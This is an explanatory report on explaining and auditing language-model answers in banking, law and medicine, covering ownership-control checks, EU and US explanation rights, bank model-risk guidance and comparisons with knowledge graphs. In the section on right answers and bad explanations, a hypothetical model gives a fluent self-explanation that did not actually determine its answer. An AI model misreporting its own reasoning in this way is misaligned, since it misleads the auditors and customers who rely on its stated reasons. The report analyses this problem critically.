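# Explainability of Language Models in High-Stakes Knowledge Work

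## What does it mean to explain and to audit a language model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Doctors, lawyers, bankers and analysts use them for knowledge-intensive tasks, which require facts about the world beyond those in the question. Examples include legal research, clinical advice and checks on a bank's new customer. Someone may have to defend the answer months later to a patient, a court or an auditor. Explainability is the extent to which anyone can tell people why a model gave a particular output. Auditability is the extent to which an independent person can later check an answer's source, reasons and repeatability, and correct its errors.

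In a hypothetical case, a bank analyst has to find out whether Anna Keller controls Cedar, a company that wants to open an account. Keller has no Cedar shares of her own, but she owns 60% of Alder, which owns 30% of Cedar, and 70% of Birch, which owns 22% of Cedar. Neither company has a majority stake in Cedar, but the usual rule adds up the shares held by all the companies that a person already controls. Keller's two companies together hold 52%, so she controls Cedar. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) applies the same rule to Italian firms.

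Banks ask because money-laundering law requires them to know who ultimately owns or controls a customer. The European Union's *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024) defines control through ownership as holding 50% plus one of the shares or votes, directly or indirectly. The European Union's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024) sets a separate test of a stake of 25% or more, and measures an indirect stake by multiplying the shares along the chain. By that method Keller holds 33.4% of Cedar, which meets the 25% test but does not determine whether she controls a majority. A model may confuse the two tests, as people easily do.

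Real ownership structures are often more complicated than this one. In the US securities filings used in *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021), parents directly held only 391 of 1,007 subsidiaries, and 209 were more than three intermediaries away.

An auditor who finds "Yes, Keller controls Cedar" in the bank's files can ask five things about it.

1. Where did it come from? Some register entry or filing should give Birch's 22%, with a date. The record of where a fact or statement came from is its provenance.
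2. Why did the system give this answer? It may have added up the votes, or it may have done something else.
3. What would have changed it? With 19% in Birch's hands the total drops to 49%, and the answer should become no. A slightly changed input of this kind, which a tester uses to see whether the output changes, is a counterfactual.
4. Can someone reproduce it next week from the same question and the same records?
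5. If the 22% was a mistake, how does someone correct it, and which other answers relied on it?

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. For example, a model can cite the right filing but give the opposite answer when asked the same thing a day later.

### Parameters and triples

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes a large language model as a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word that might follow. In the book's example, the model takes in "So long and thanks for" and assigns 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". The program picks one word, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Real models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds of calculation. The model answers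 a question about Cedar the same way, and it doesn't look anything up unless someone has connected it to a search tool or a database.

The model calculates the probabilities using its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has billions of them. In the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, the program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the central step, attention, which replaces each token's list with a weighted sum of the lists of the tokens in the text. The weights depend on how well the tokens match. The process ends with a score for each possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters over a vast amount of text, each time making the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

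One sentence about Birch's stake in Cedar therefore shifts a great many parameters by tiny amounts, and millions of sentences about other things shift the same parameters. Whatever the model retains about Birch is a pattern across them, so an auditor could print out every parameter and not find one that records the 22% stake. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Florian Boge between opacity that comes from how people prepare the data and tune the training, which is often reducible, and opacity in how a network encodes knowledge, which is irreducible. "Irreducible" may prove too strong, since researchers can now read parts of a model's internals, but it roughly describes what a bank's auditor faces.

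A structured knowledge base, by contrast, stores explicit facts that people can list, query, source and edit one by one. In a knowledge graph, one type of structured knowledge base, the facts link entities by named relations. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Birch, owns shares in, Cedar), and the graph can attach the 22% and the date to that link. Bellomarini and colleagues had such a graph of Italian companies for 2018, with almost seven million people and companies and 6.25 million ownership links. Anyone with access can inspect a single link.

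Designers can build provenance into a system. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, Capozzi and Helbing (2026) built a graph from seven million notices in the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce. The graph links a person to a company only through a node for the official notice that reported the event, so a reviewer can trace each connection to its source. But Capozzi and Helbing used a language model to extract some names from free-text notices in three languages, and for those names a reviewer has to check the model's extraction as well as the notice.

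A well-sourced fact can also be too imprecise to answer the question. The British register of people with significant control reports shareholdings only in bands, the lowest running from 25% to 50%, so an entry in that band could mean 26% or 49%. If the person's other companies hold a further 10%, that difference determines who controls the firm, but tracing the fact to the register won't reveal the exact shareholding.

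Knowledge graphs and language models differ most in how they can be corrected. In a graph, someone changes one link. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs*, distinguish links that are out of date from links that were always wrong. A stake that Birch sold last month belongs in the history because it was real the month before, whereas a stake that a clerk mistyped was never real. Any conclusions that relied on the link must then be reviewed. For company control, existing rules find the affected conclusions and derive them again if another chain of ownership still supports them. Zhang and colleagues list this problem as unresolved for the looser mixture of memos, summaries and stored answers that language-model systems produce, where repair depends on which links someone recorded at the time. The model itself has no entry to change. An analyst can supply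 a corrected filing with the next question, which may fix the next answer but does not change the model's parameters.

### Two words that officials use in opposite senses

Terms in this field are used inconsistently. ISO/IEC (2025), which jointly issue international computing standards, acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" and define explainability as the property that enables a given audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Financial regulators have no common definition either, according to *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025). US agencies ask how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms.

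Sources disagree most over the terms "explainability" and "interpretability". The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), uses interpretability for the inner workings of a model and explainability for the reasons for its decisions. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, uses explainability for the mechanisms and interpretability for what the output means given the system's purpose. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) argues for NIST's usage with the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

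A buyer can therefore tell little from a promise that a system is "interpretable" without knowing whether the seller is using the American or the European definition. Atakishiyev and colleagues use the European distinction to divide research on language models, and this report uses it from here on. Interpretability is how far people can understand the inner workings that produced an output, and explainability is how far anyone can tell them why the system produced that output.

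EDPS illustrates interpretability with a formula that prices a house at 100,000, plus 50 for each square metre, 10,000 for each room, and 30,000 times a score for the postal code. Each of the model's four parameters has a plain meaning. A flat of 100 square metres with four rooms and a score of 2 is priced at 205,000. The formula is a global explanation because it covers how the model arrives at any of its outputs, while "the postal code accounts for 60,000 of the 205,000" is a local explanation because it covers one output. The counterfactual is also easy to work out, since one room fewer lowers the price by 10,000. The model is understandable by design, which ISO/IEC call intrinsic interpretability in the final draft of their specification. They add that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify.

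For large networks, people mostly resort to post hoc explanations, which a method produces after the output without changing the model. EDPS gives the example of a network that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. A method called LIME alters parts of the image many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. A heatmap then marks the regions that affected the prediction. Atakishiyev and colleagues write the general task as a search for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g) + λΩ(g). L measures how far g departs from the real model f on inputs close to the one being explained, Ω measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how heavily complication counts. A simpler explanation usually fits less closely. The fit also holds only near that one X-ray, so another patient's X-ray needs its own explanation.

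### Right answers, bad explanations

A faithful explanation reflects what determined the model's output. A plausible explanation convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Herrera distinguishes both from truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts. The Keller case shows why these three properties need separate terms.

Suppose a model correctly answers that Keller controls Cedar and explains that her two companies together hold 52%. This is a self-explanation, the reasons a model itself states for its answer, and it is true and plausible. The auditor then changes Birch's stake in the question from 22% to 12%, which lowers the total to 42%. The model still says that Keller controls Cedar and gives another fluent reason. This is good evidence that the percentages did not decide the first answer either, and so that the first explanation was not faithful. The model may have relied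 instead on news stories in its training text about "Keller's company Cedar".

A different system answers no and shows its working: 60% of 30%, plus 70% of 22%, makes 33.4%, which is less than half. The answer is wrong, but the working is what the system really computed. An analyst who knows the rules will soon see that it multiplied the percentages along the chains, as the 25% test requires, when the control test calls for adding up votes. An auditor should prefer this system because she can locate its fault and predict which other customers it affects.

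ISO/IEC's draft has useful terms for the difference between these cases. A rationale identifies what affected the decision, while a justification gives enough information to reach the decision, without assuming anything about what influenced the system. For a single file, a justification may be all the bank needs. If the analyst can confirm in the register that Keller's companies hold 52%, the conclusion stands regardless of how the model reached it. Faithfulness matters more when nobody can check the reasons independently, as with a judgement that a customer's account of his wealth is credible. It also matters when the bank wants to rely on the same model for the next thousand customers, because a justification for one answer doesn't show how the model will reach the others.

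### Reproducing an answer, and what a log proves

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the program that picks each token usually draws at random from the model's probabilities. In the University of Washington's course slides *Large Language Models*, "The city of Paris is" continues with "the capital of France" when the program always takes the most probable token, with "known for its stunning architecture" when it draws only from the likelier tokens, and with "accordion Tuesday gravel" when it draws from all of them. The program divides each token's score by a setting called temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most probable token. At a temperature of 0.5, the 44% for "all" in the textbook example rises to 58%, and the 8% for "that" falls to 2%.

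Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so one early difference can change the rest of an answer, including its reasons. If a model answers yes about Keller nine times in ten, an auditor who repeats the question ten times has a 65% chance of seeing at least one no. Ten matching answers would suggest that the model's answer is stable, but they could all be wrong.

Turning off a model's randomness does not guarantee the same answer every time. Computers round numbers, and on a shared service the rounding can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. This can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. The supplier may also replace the model without changing the product's name. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a complaint from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, that nobody can understand, explain or reproduce some AI results,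 and so nobody can critically assess them.

The usual way to make a model's answer auditable is to keep a log. A useful log records the full prompt, including any standing instructions the analyst never saw, the documents the system supplied, the exact model version and settings, the output, and the name of whoever approved it. If nobody can tamper with it, the log shows that this version produced this text from this input at this time. That matters in finance, where a reviewer has to judge a decision by the evidence available on the day. The log also lets a later tester rerun the prompt, provided the supplier still offers that version. It does not show that the answer was true or that the model relied on the documents it was given, and it contains no reasons beyond those the model wrote down.

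Some systems record more. In *VADAOrchestra* (2026), an analyst at a central bank asks about the largest exposures of a fictional Bank Gamma. A language model chooses the tools, and a separate logic engine does the reasoning. Two borrowers account for 14.375% and 16.375% of the bank's capital, each within the limits, but a fund connects them and the combined figure is 30.75%. The system keeps every tool call and every rule as a program in Vadalog, a logic language. An auditor with that program and the same data can derive the 30.75% again without the language model, or change one loan and see how the result changes. The program does not show why the language model chose those tools and wrote those rules, or whether it would do so again.

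## What must an explanation do to satisfy the law and regulators?

A customer who has been turned down, a bank examiner and a doctor need different things from an explanation, and they rely on different laws to get them. Europe's leading ruling concerns the customer, in a case about a phone contract in Austria.

### The customer's right to an explanation

A mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient, although her credit score was good, according to the consumer-law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered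 Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information, but the company withheld part of it as a trade secret, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not sufficiently concise or intelligible. The court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote such a counterfactual, in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. She can check the £30,000 against her payslips without seeing the model.

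For language models, the important words are "actually applied", because they in effect require a faithful explanation. A lender that passes on a language model's explanation of its own decision does not meet this requirement if something else determined the outcome. The court did not say how a company should establish what its model actually applied. A post on Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the judges gave no further detail on how to describe "the procedure and principles". Three of the post's authors represented Dun & Bradstreet in the case.

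A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national provisions that generally deny access when it would compromise a trade secret, such as the Austrian one that Dun & Bradstreet relied on.

Commentators disagree about how much CK's side won. *Dun & Bradstreet*, a legal article published by Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions, because the court excluded in-depth technical information, which people may need to assess a system independently, and added a burdensome balancing procedure. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, reads the ruling more generously. On that reading, a national court can consider limited disclosure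 of the algorithm, for example to the judge alone, if someone needs it to assess what the company has told her.

That would help a judge to catch a false explanation, but CK would still have to trust the judge's assessment. She would also need the stamina for a long case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Vienna court decided to refer its questions to the CJEU in February 2022 and got its answer three years later. The critics are probably right that few refused customers will get that far. A counterfactual also shows an applicant only what would have got her accepted, not whether the lender was entitled to use that factor.

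The right is also limited because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank whose analyst reads a language model's draft and then decides can argue that a human made the decision. The CJEU weakened that argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treats a credit score as a decision in its own right if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to an analyst who approves whatever the model drafts, though a court would have to examine how she actually works. Only individuals have these rights, so in the previous section's example, Keller might be able to ask the bank for an explanation, but her company, Cedar, could not.

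### The AI Act's right, and when it starts

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with human decisions that rely on AI. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European federation of consumer groups, lists the conditions for this right. The system must be high-risk and listed in the Act's Annex III, outside the annex's second category. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit checks on individuals qualify as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes for the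 leasing industry. That entry does not cover a bank's check on who controls a corporate customer, so the check would have to fall under another entry in the annex.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke concludes that the GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet*, already provides most of what Article 86 does, and that Article 86 will mainly add information about the AI system's role in the procedure. He sees no significant difference in scope between the two laws, but there seems to be one. If a loan officer reads the file and then follows a model's recommendation, the decision may not count as "solely" automated under the GDPR, but she has still based it on the model's output, which is what Article 86 covers.

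People probably cannot rely on Article 86 in practice until 2 December 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves Article 86 itself unchanged, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. The later date is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and no article of the Omnibus states it. A claimant could counter that anyone can read Annex III and see that a credit model is on the list.

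Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems introduced before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. Later copies of an unchanged design share the exemption, because the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model came into service. On a literal reading, a private lender that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never changes its design would never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. For language models, the exemption will depend largely on whether a supplier's routine replacement of the underlying model counts as a significant change. Until the Act applies, a European customer who is refused has to rely on the GDPR, which makes the limits of the *Dun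 & Bradstreet* ruling more important.

### What American lenders and banks owe

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, also entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The regulation's sample form offers phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which name the factor. The European ruling also requires the company to explain how it used the data. Both systems require the real reasons, so a lender in either place takes a risk if it copies a language model's self-explanation into the refusal letter.

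A bank's obligations to its supervisors are much looser. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on models with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replacing a 2011 document that bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The agencies left out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They also left out simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes that have no such theory behind them.

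If a bank considering Cedar as a customer uses a statistical model to estimate whether Cedar will default on a loan, the guidance applies. It does not apply if the bank uses a language model to read the filings and report that Keller controls Cedar, or a program that adds up Keller's votes by a fixed rule. These are the least and most explainable ways to answer the control question, and the guidance gives the bank no reason to prefer one to the other.

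The guidance is mild, even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that non-compliance alone will not lead to supervisory criticism. According to the law-firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the agencies still expect a bank to understand a supplier's model "to the extent possible" and monitor its performance.

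The OCC withdrew older documents at the same time. One was a 2021 handbook booklet that, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, required someone to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. Another was a 2021 statement on model risk in systems that help banks comply with money-laundering law, as the check on Keller is meant to do.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but by early December 2026 they had apparently not done so. Regulators were nonetheless asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape's *AGs warn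 Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that in September a group of attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) filled part of the gap by announcing a framework for the agency's own examiners. "Super intelligence" is a recent executive order's term for AI, and the framework mostly concerns the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. In the framework itself, OCC (2026) tells examiners to judge a system by what could go wrong rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, documentation and auditability, and independent challenge, but explainability is not a separate component.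 Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, stresses that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner may therefore ask for a log of what the model did, but the framework sets no standard for how well a bank must explain an answer.

Canada is stricter. Guideline E-23 from OSFI, the federal supervisor of banks and insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027. In July, Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that firms had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. In the 2023 draft, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, OSFI expected model validators to make sure that relevant stakeholders can understand the model.

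The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter still, and says firms must not consider a supplier's model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. Applied literally, this would rule out every commercial language model, since no customer fully understands one. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the financial firms that responded only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

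### What a doctor must be able to review

American law makes explanation a condition of lighter regulation for some medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that doesn't meet the conditions is still legal, but its maker is subject to FDA regulation.

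An explanation that passes this test resembles what the previous section called a justification. If a program recommends a lower dose and shows the patient's kidney results next to the relevant passage of a guideline, a doctor can decide whether they support the recommendation without knowing how the program arrived at it. A language model that supplies good references might therefore seem to do well on this test, even if the references had no influence on its answer. But the doctor can review only what she sees, and a well-sourced argument for a drug will not show her that the model ignored an allergy in the patient's notes.

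### Should a better model need less explaining?

Strict rules on explanation may keep out models that would make fewer mistakes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, make the fullest case for relaxing them. They observe that supervisors usually apply stricter rules to riskier models, and that a lack of explainability is one reason a model is considered risky. As a result, the models that are hardest to explain tend to face the strictest rules. Requiring an exact account of how a deep neural network's inputs produced its output in effect bans the network, because nobody can conclusively give one. Common methods such as SHAP and LIME only approximate what a model does. A ban could deprive banks of better ways to manage risk and serve their customers.

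Their first proposal is that developers who choose a complex model over a simpler one should have to show how much better it performs across a variety of scenarios. Their second is that supervisors could allow a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. In return, the bank would monitor the model's outputs and frequently test whether its results are stable and repeatable, with some tests done by outside testers. The bank might also need tighter control of its data and more human oversight. An automatic circuit breaker could halt the model in extreme conditions, and for the most consequential uses the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

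Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, because a bank gains when such a model makes its loans look safe. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or limit how far these models can lower the capital requirement. Basel III, the international standard on bank capital, already sets a floor for ordinary internal models at 72.5% of the result under the standard method. If the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for AI models without naming a figure. A floor of 85%, for example, would raise the bank's figure to €85 billion, so it would gain much less from using an opaque model.

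All this assumes that complex models perform better. In a 2023 report cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, OSFI and the Global Risk Institute doubt that they always do. A later section discusses how much accuracy is lost by using an explainable model.

BEUC's position conflicts with the idea of a waiver, though BEUC does not answer this argument directly. In its view, people refused credit, insurance or a job need an explanation to spot mistakes, recognise discrimination and decide whether to complain. It wants deployers to give explanations without waiting for a request. If they think they owe no explanation, it wants them to say why within a short, fixed time. If an explanation suggests a breach of the AI Act, the consumer could take it to the authorities. These are recommendations for future EU guidelines, and some are ambitious. For instance, BEUC hopes an explanation might reveal biased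 data or a lack of proper validation. One customer's explanation will rarely do that, because bias usually shows only when someone compares many decisions.

BEUC's basic point survives that criticism, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a simple model wrongly refuses five applicants in every hundred, and a complex model whose decisions nobody can challenge wrongly refuses three. On accuracy alone, the complex model is better. But if explanations allow three of the simple model's five wrongly refused applicants to get their refusals overturned, only two remain wrongly refused. If explanations help only one of the five, four remain wrongly refused, and the complex model is still better. Which model is better therefore depends partly on how often explanations lead people to correct errors, and neither side of the dispute offers figures for that.

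The two positions also overlap. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that customers should get simple explanations and a way to complain, and they recommend counterfactuals for people without technical training. A bank can produce a counterfactual for an opaque model by changing the inputs and running the model again. Even if a European bank supervisor waived its own standards, customers would keep their rights under the GDPR.

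The case for a waiver is strongest for models such as those that predict loan defaults, because a bank can compare thousands of predictions with what borrowers later did. It is much weaker for a language model that judges whether a customer's account of his wealth is credible. The bank may never learn the truth, so it cannot easily show that the model outperforms a simpler method. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues see the same difficulty in newer uses of generative AI, where testers often lack known right answers. They would also limit waivers to models with a small explainability gap. They do not say whether large language models would qualify, but they note that firms using these models do not know how the suppliers trained them, and think this may limit the models to low-risk work.

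## How do language models compare with structured knowledge bases?

Supervisors would worry less about opaque models if every fact behind an answer came from a structured knowledge base, which an examiner could open and check. The largest open one is Wikidata, a knowledge graph that anyone can edit. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) reports that it has more than 120 million entities. Keeping it accurate takes a lot of work, and since 2019 researchers have asked whether a language model, which learns facts from text without anyone entering them, could serve as a knowledge base instead.

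### The LAMA test

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues proposed the idea in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), along with a test called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). They rewrote known facts, such as a person's place of birth in Wikidata, as sentences with a gap: "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___." A model ranked about 21,000 words by how likely each was to fill the gap, and scored only if the right word came first. Each relation had one hand-written sentence pattern, and every answer had to be a single token.

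The best model was BERT-large, which Google had trained to fill gaps in Wikipedia articles and books. It gave Rome and Florence each about a one-in-six chance of being Conti's birthplace. The correct answer was Florence, but BERT ranked Rome slightly higher, so it received no credit. Across 41 Wikidata relations and 34,039 facts, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on average. Always guessing the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. BERT reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations such as which countries have diplomatic ties. It scored 1.4% on dates of birth, which came from a separate set of facts.

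Petroni and colleagues also had a conventional program build a small knowledge graph from Wikipedia sentences that stated the same facts. With generous help in matching names, that graph scored 33.8%, hardly better than BERT. But it was a weak baseline, since Wikidata, which supplied the right answers, would have scored 100%. Petroni and colleagues appropriately concluded only that language models might one day replace knowledge bases that software extracts from text.

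The paper also warned that BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) reviews later experiments that support this warning. BERT's accuracy fell sharply when testers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt, and models answered paraphrases of the same question differently. Further training reduced both problems. Petroni and colleagues argued, however, that testing with a single sentence pattern gives only a lower bound on the facts that can be retrieved from a model, since another wording might have drawn out the right answer.

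### Alan Turing by prediction and by lookup

*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski et al., 2021) compared GPT-3, then one of the largest models, with structured knowledge bases such as Wikidata. Most of its examples concern the computing pioneer Alan Turing. It concluded that models could not broadly replace knowledge bases but could help people maintain them. GPT-3 is now very old, so each of its failures needs checking against newer models.

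GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing died in the town of" with "Warrington", but Turing died in Wilmslow. Razniewski and colleagues found a possible source of the error in reports of a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near his birthplace. They could not confirm this because the model kept no record of where its answer came from. There was also no indication of which parameters or training documents to change to fix the error. Newer models get many more facts right, so a current one will very probably name Wilmslow. But its parameters still hold no record of sources, even if the system around it can fetch documents to cite or a researcher can search its training data.

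In a knowledge base, the source can come back with the answer. Wikidata users write their questions in SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs of this kind. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) gives the example of a statement about average income in Albany, New Zealand. A query for it looks like this, with readable names in place of Wikidata's numeric codes:

```
SELECT ?income ?source ?year WHERE {
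  wd:Albany    p:per_capita_income         ?statement .
  ?statement   ps:per_capita_income        ?income ;
               pq:statement_supported_by   ?source ;
               pq:point_in_time            ?year .
}
```

The words with question marks are blanks for the database to fill. The first line inside the braces finds the statement about Albany's income, and the other three fetch its value, source and year. The query returns 31,800 New Zealand dollars, with the 2018 New Zealand census as the source and 2018 as the year. For most statements, the source is in a separate attached reference, which a query can reach by following one more link. The reader still has to open the census to see whether it gives that figure.

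Listing everything on a topic is also easier with a knowledge base. In 2021 there were 73 winners of the Turing Award, and one query to Wikidata returned them all. GPT-3's suggestions included two real winners and Stuart Shieber, who had not won. Newer models write better lists, but nobody can tell from a list whether it is complete. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4o-mini one hundred times for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush. In 52 runs it gave about 21 facts, and in another 32 it gave about 38. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) found that the problem persists in a more recent model, Google's Gemma 4, which gave 63,900 facts about San Francisco when asked in Spanish but only 51,200 in English.

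Wikidata explicitly records that Alan Turing never married, as (Alan Turing, spouse, no value). GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington", at 21%, and "Alan Turing and his wife" with his mother's name. These prompts were a little unfair, because they presuppose a wife and GPT-3 could only continue the text. A later test allowed empty answers. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) took 100 marriages that GPT-4.1 had stated in only one direction and prompted it for the other. The model named the right spouse in 9% of cases, left the answer empty in 13%, and made one up in the remaining 78%. These cases were hard by construction, since the model had already failed to state the reverse fact once, but a wrong name in a customer file is still much worse than a blank.

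Language models have improved most at telling apart things with the same name. GPT-3 continued "Turing was a famous" with "mathematician", "computer" and "code", mixing up the man and the machine named after him. A knowledge base avoids this by giving each entity its own identifier. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5-mini handled 99 of 100 names correctly when given the fact in which each appeared and a list of possible matches. Smaller open models do less well. In Giordano and colleagues' tests, 78% of the decisions to merge a name into an existing entity were right.

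Language models often have broader coverage than structured knowledge bases. GPT-3 correctly named three of Turing's colleagues at a time when no major knowledge base had a relation for "worked with". Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 entities that GPT-5.1 had named in 2026 and found that Wikidata lacked 36.8% of them. Web searches confirmed that 90.5% of the missing entities exist.

Extracting facts from a language model is also much cheaper than compiling them by earlier methods. The 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues cites an estimate that manual projects cost $2 to $6 per triple and automated ones 1 to 15 cents. Extracting triples from GPT-4o-mini cost about a hundredth of a cent per correct triple. This figure excludes the cost of training the model and of identifying the correct triples.

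### Gaps and stale entries in knowledge bases

Razniewski and colleagues may have judged knowledge bases too favorably. In one of their own examples, Wikidata listed the AI researcher Yann LeCun as a citizen of France only, though he is also a citizen of the United States. A reader could not have told from the entry that anything was missing.

This can be serious for a bank. Suppose the ownership graph in the earlier example lacks Birch's 22% stake in Cedar. The program adds up Keller's votes, gets 30%, and reports that she does not control the company. It gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can inspect every step without seeing that a link is missing. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, a critique of the field's standards, attributes the difficulty to the "open-world assumption", under which the absence of a statement is not evidence that it is true or false.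 An explicit "no value" helps, but someone has to enter it. Zappa adds that a knowledge base has no standard way to declare which topics it covers, so neither a person nor a program can tell whether a fact is missing from the data or does not exist.

Small samples give a rough idea of how much structured knowledge bases are missing. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) checked 76 facts produced by language models against Wikidata and found no entry for 13 of them, or 17%. Wikidata confirmed 11 of 12 birth years but none of nine claims about who had influenced whom. Its coverage seems much better for facts that fit a standard field.

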